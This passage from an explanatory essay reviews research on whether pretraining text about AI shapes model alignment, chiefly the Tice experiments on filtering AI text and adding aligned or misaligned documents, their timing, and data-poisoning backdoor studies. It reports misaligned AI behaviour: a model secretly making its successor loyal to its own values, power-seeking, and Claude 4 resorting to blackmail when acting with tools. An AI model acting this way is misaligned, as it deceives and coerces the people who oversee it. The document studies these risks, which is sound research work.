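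Lermen worries that this version shifts the blame from AI companies to novelists and critics. Even if the stories were the cause, he argues, a company that trained a dangerous model on them would still be responsible for it. He also expects the explanation to matter less for more capable systems, because power is useful for almost any goal and a system that plans well could work this out without reading it in a story. If he is right, removing the stories might stop a model from imitating a hostile AI but would not stop it from seeking power as a means to its goals.

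### Changing what the corpus contains about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the story explanation more directly by changing the corpus. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. They left one corpus unfiltered. In another, they replaced documents that mentioned AI or hostile nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000 with more text from the rest of the corpus. The filter removed 9.3 percent of the web text.

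The other two corpora were unfiltered but contained extra documents, about 1 percent of the total, that language models had written for the experiment. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one corpus and well in the other. Only some of them were stories, such as science fiction passages or film plots, while others resembled news articles, research papers or textbook chapters.

They then gave the models 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. For 2,671 of the questions, the added documents described similar situations, with an average of nearly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents and tested whether the effect carried over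 to new situations. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, in percent.

| Corpus | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Matching questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Misaligned documents added | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Aligned documents added | 9 | 6 | 13 |

The last row is strong evidence that what a corpus contains about AI can affect a model's choices. The aligned documents reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points on matching questions and 34 on held-out ones. Much of the advantage remained after all four models received the same post-training.

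The evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm is weaker. Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on the matching questions, but the filter removed friendly and neutral discussions of AI along with the hostile ones, so the drop doesn't show which kind mattered.

The unfiltered model's score of 45 percent may reflect a preference for one answer position as well as a learned tendency to misbehave. A model that picks at random between two options chooses the misaligned one 50 percent of the time, and so does a model that always picks the first option, because each question appeared in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest position preference, which may have pulled its score toward 50.

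Adding misaligned documents had little effect by comparison. It raised misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent on the matching questions and left them at 40 percent on the held-out ones. After post-training, the model trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, 27 percent compared with 35 percent. It also made fewer on the held-out questions and under all four instructions the researchers tried.

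Tice's team suggests that a model exposed to a lot of bad behavior early in training may be easier to steer away from it later. That is plausible, since post-training can only discourage a behavior that the model can represent. But the team trained only one model per corpus, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### When the model sees the text

The misaligned documents had a much larger effect when the model saw them only late in training. Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining alone in one version, and in a short stage after midtraining in another.

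| When the model saw misaligned documents | Tokens of these documents | Matching questions | Held-out questions | Matching questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |

These results are better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment than the original comparison was. Scores of 60 to 73.5 percent are well above chance, the effect carried over to held-out questions, and post-training did not remove it.

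But they also show that more bad text does not always produce worse behavior. The model that saw misaligned documents throughout training received the same midtraining documents as the model in the third row, plus ten times as many tokens of them beforehand, yet it made fewer misaligned choices both before and after post-training. Ranking the four models by their number of misaligned documents would have wrongly predicted that it was the worst.

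The effect of timing is not well understood. The text a model sees last may influence it most, but that does not explain why earlier exposure to the same kind of text would help. In the model that saw misaligned documents throughout, misaligned choices fell sharply at the start of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The researchers did not expect this and could not trace it to a mistake in their setup.

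### Articles, fiction and multiple choice

Tice's team separately tested adding two collections of fiction, and neither reduced misaligned choices nearly as much as the documents about high-stakes decisions. The first contained public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. The second contained stories about a virtuous character called by a special name instead of "AI". These stories did help somewhat when the prompt identified the model as that character, which resembles the effect of the name "Claude".

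The researchers suggest that novels contain a lot of scenery and plot, and that a small model may not be able to apply lessons from a raft trip to a decision about its successor. Kutasov's stories did help, but those experiments used larger models and stories based on Claude's constitution. If fiction about good AI has a weak effect, fiction about evil AI may also have a weak effect, and articles that explain how an AI might deceive its developers could matter more than films about killer robots. No experiment has yet compared the effects of such articles with those of fiction about hostile AI.

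The multiple-choice format also limits what the Tice study can show about blackmail. The models only had to pick a letter, and at 6.9 billion parameters they could not have carried out a long task with tools. The aligned documents may have taught them which answer an AI is supposed to give without changing what they would do if they found secrets in an inbox. Anthropic describes a similar gap in Claude 4, which had learned to behave well in conversation but still resorted to blackmail when it could take actions. The aligned corpus also did not protect Tice's models from emergent misalignment.

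### Number or share

If hostile text about AI makes models misbehave, developers need to know whether the number of such documents or their share of the corpus matters. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data, suggests that a small share can be enough. In 2025 experiments by Souly's team, the same 250 or so malicious documents worked about as well when their share of the corpus was 43 times smaller. *Story Imprinting* reports that 100 stories about sabotage, 1.7 percent of the training data, were enough to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a trigger.

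If ordinary stories worked the same way, filtering would be nearly useless unless it was almost perfect. If a corpus contained a million stories about hostile AI and a filter caught 99 percent of them, their share would fall a hundredfold, but 10,000 stories would remain, 40 times as many as the poisoning experiments needed. Doubling the rest of the corpus would not help either, because the number of stories would stay the same.

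However, the rest of the corpus usually hardly mentions a planted trigger, so a few documents can determine what the model learns about it. The effect of stories about hostile AI also depends on everything else the corpus contains about AI. When texts contradict each other, the share of texts on each side seems to matter more, as it did for the models trained on both correct solutions and a coherent false system.

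Some of the Tice results look like competition of this kind. The aligned documents worked well even when no hostile text was removed. They reduced misaligned choices to 9 percent with the unfiltered corpus and 4 percent with the filtered one, so the natural text about AI made little difference once they were added. After post-training, the unfiltered version did slightly better, with 13 percent misaligned choices against 16 percent for the filtered version.

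Other results suggest that the number of misaligned documents matters more than their share of the text. The total amount was the same in midtraining and in the short stage afterwards, but the documents made up about 1 percent of the text in midtraining and half in the later stage. Even so, the rates of misaligned choices on the matching questions differed by only about 6 points, and by 1 point after post-training. The stages also came at different times, which could have hidden or exaggerated an effect of share.

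Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text is enough to change how aligned a model is. To find out, researchers could add the same number of misaligned documents to corpora of different sizes, always at the same point in training, and repeat the experiment with their share of the corpus held constant.
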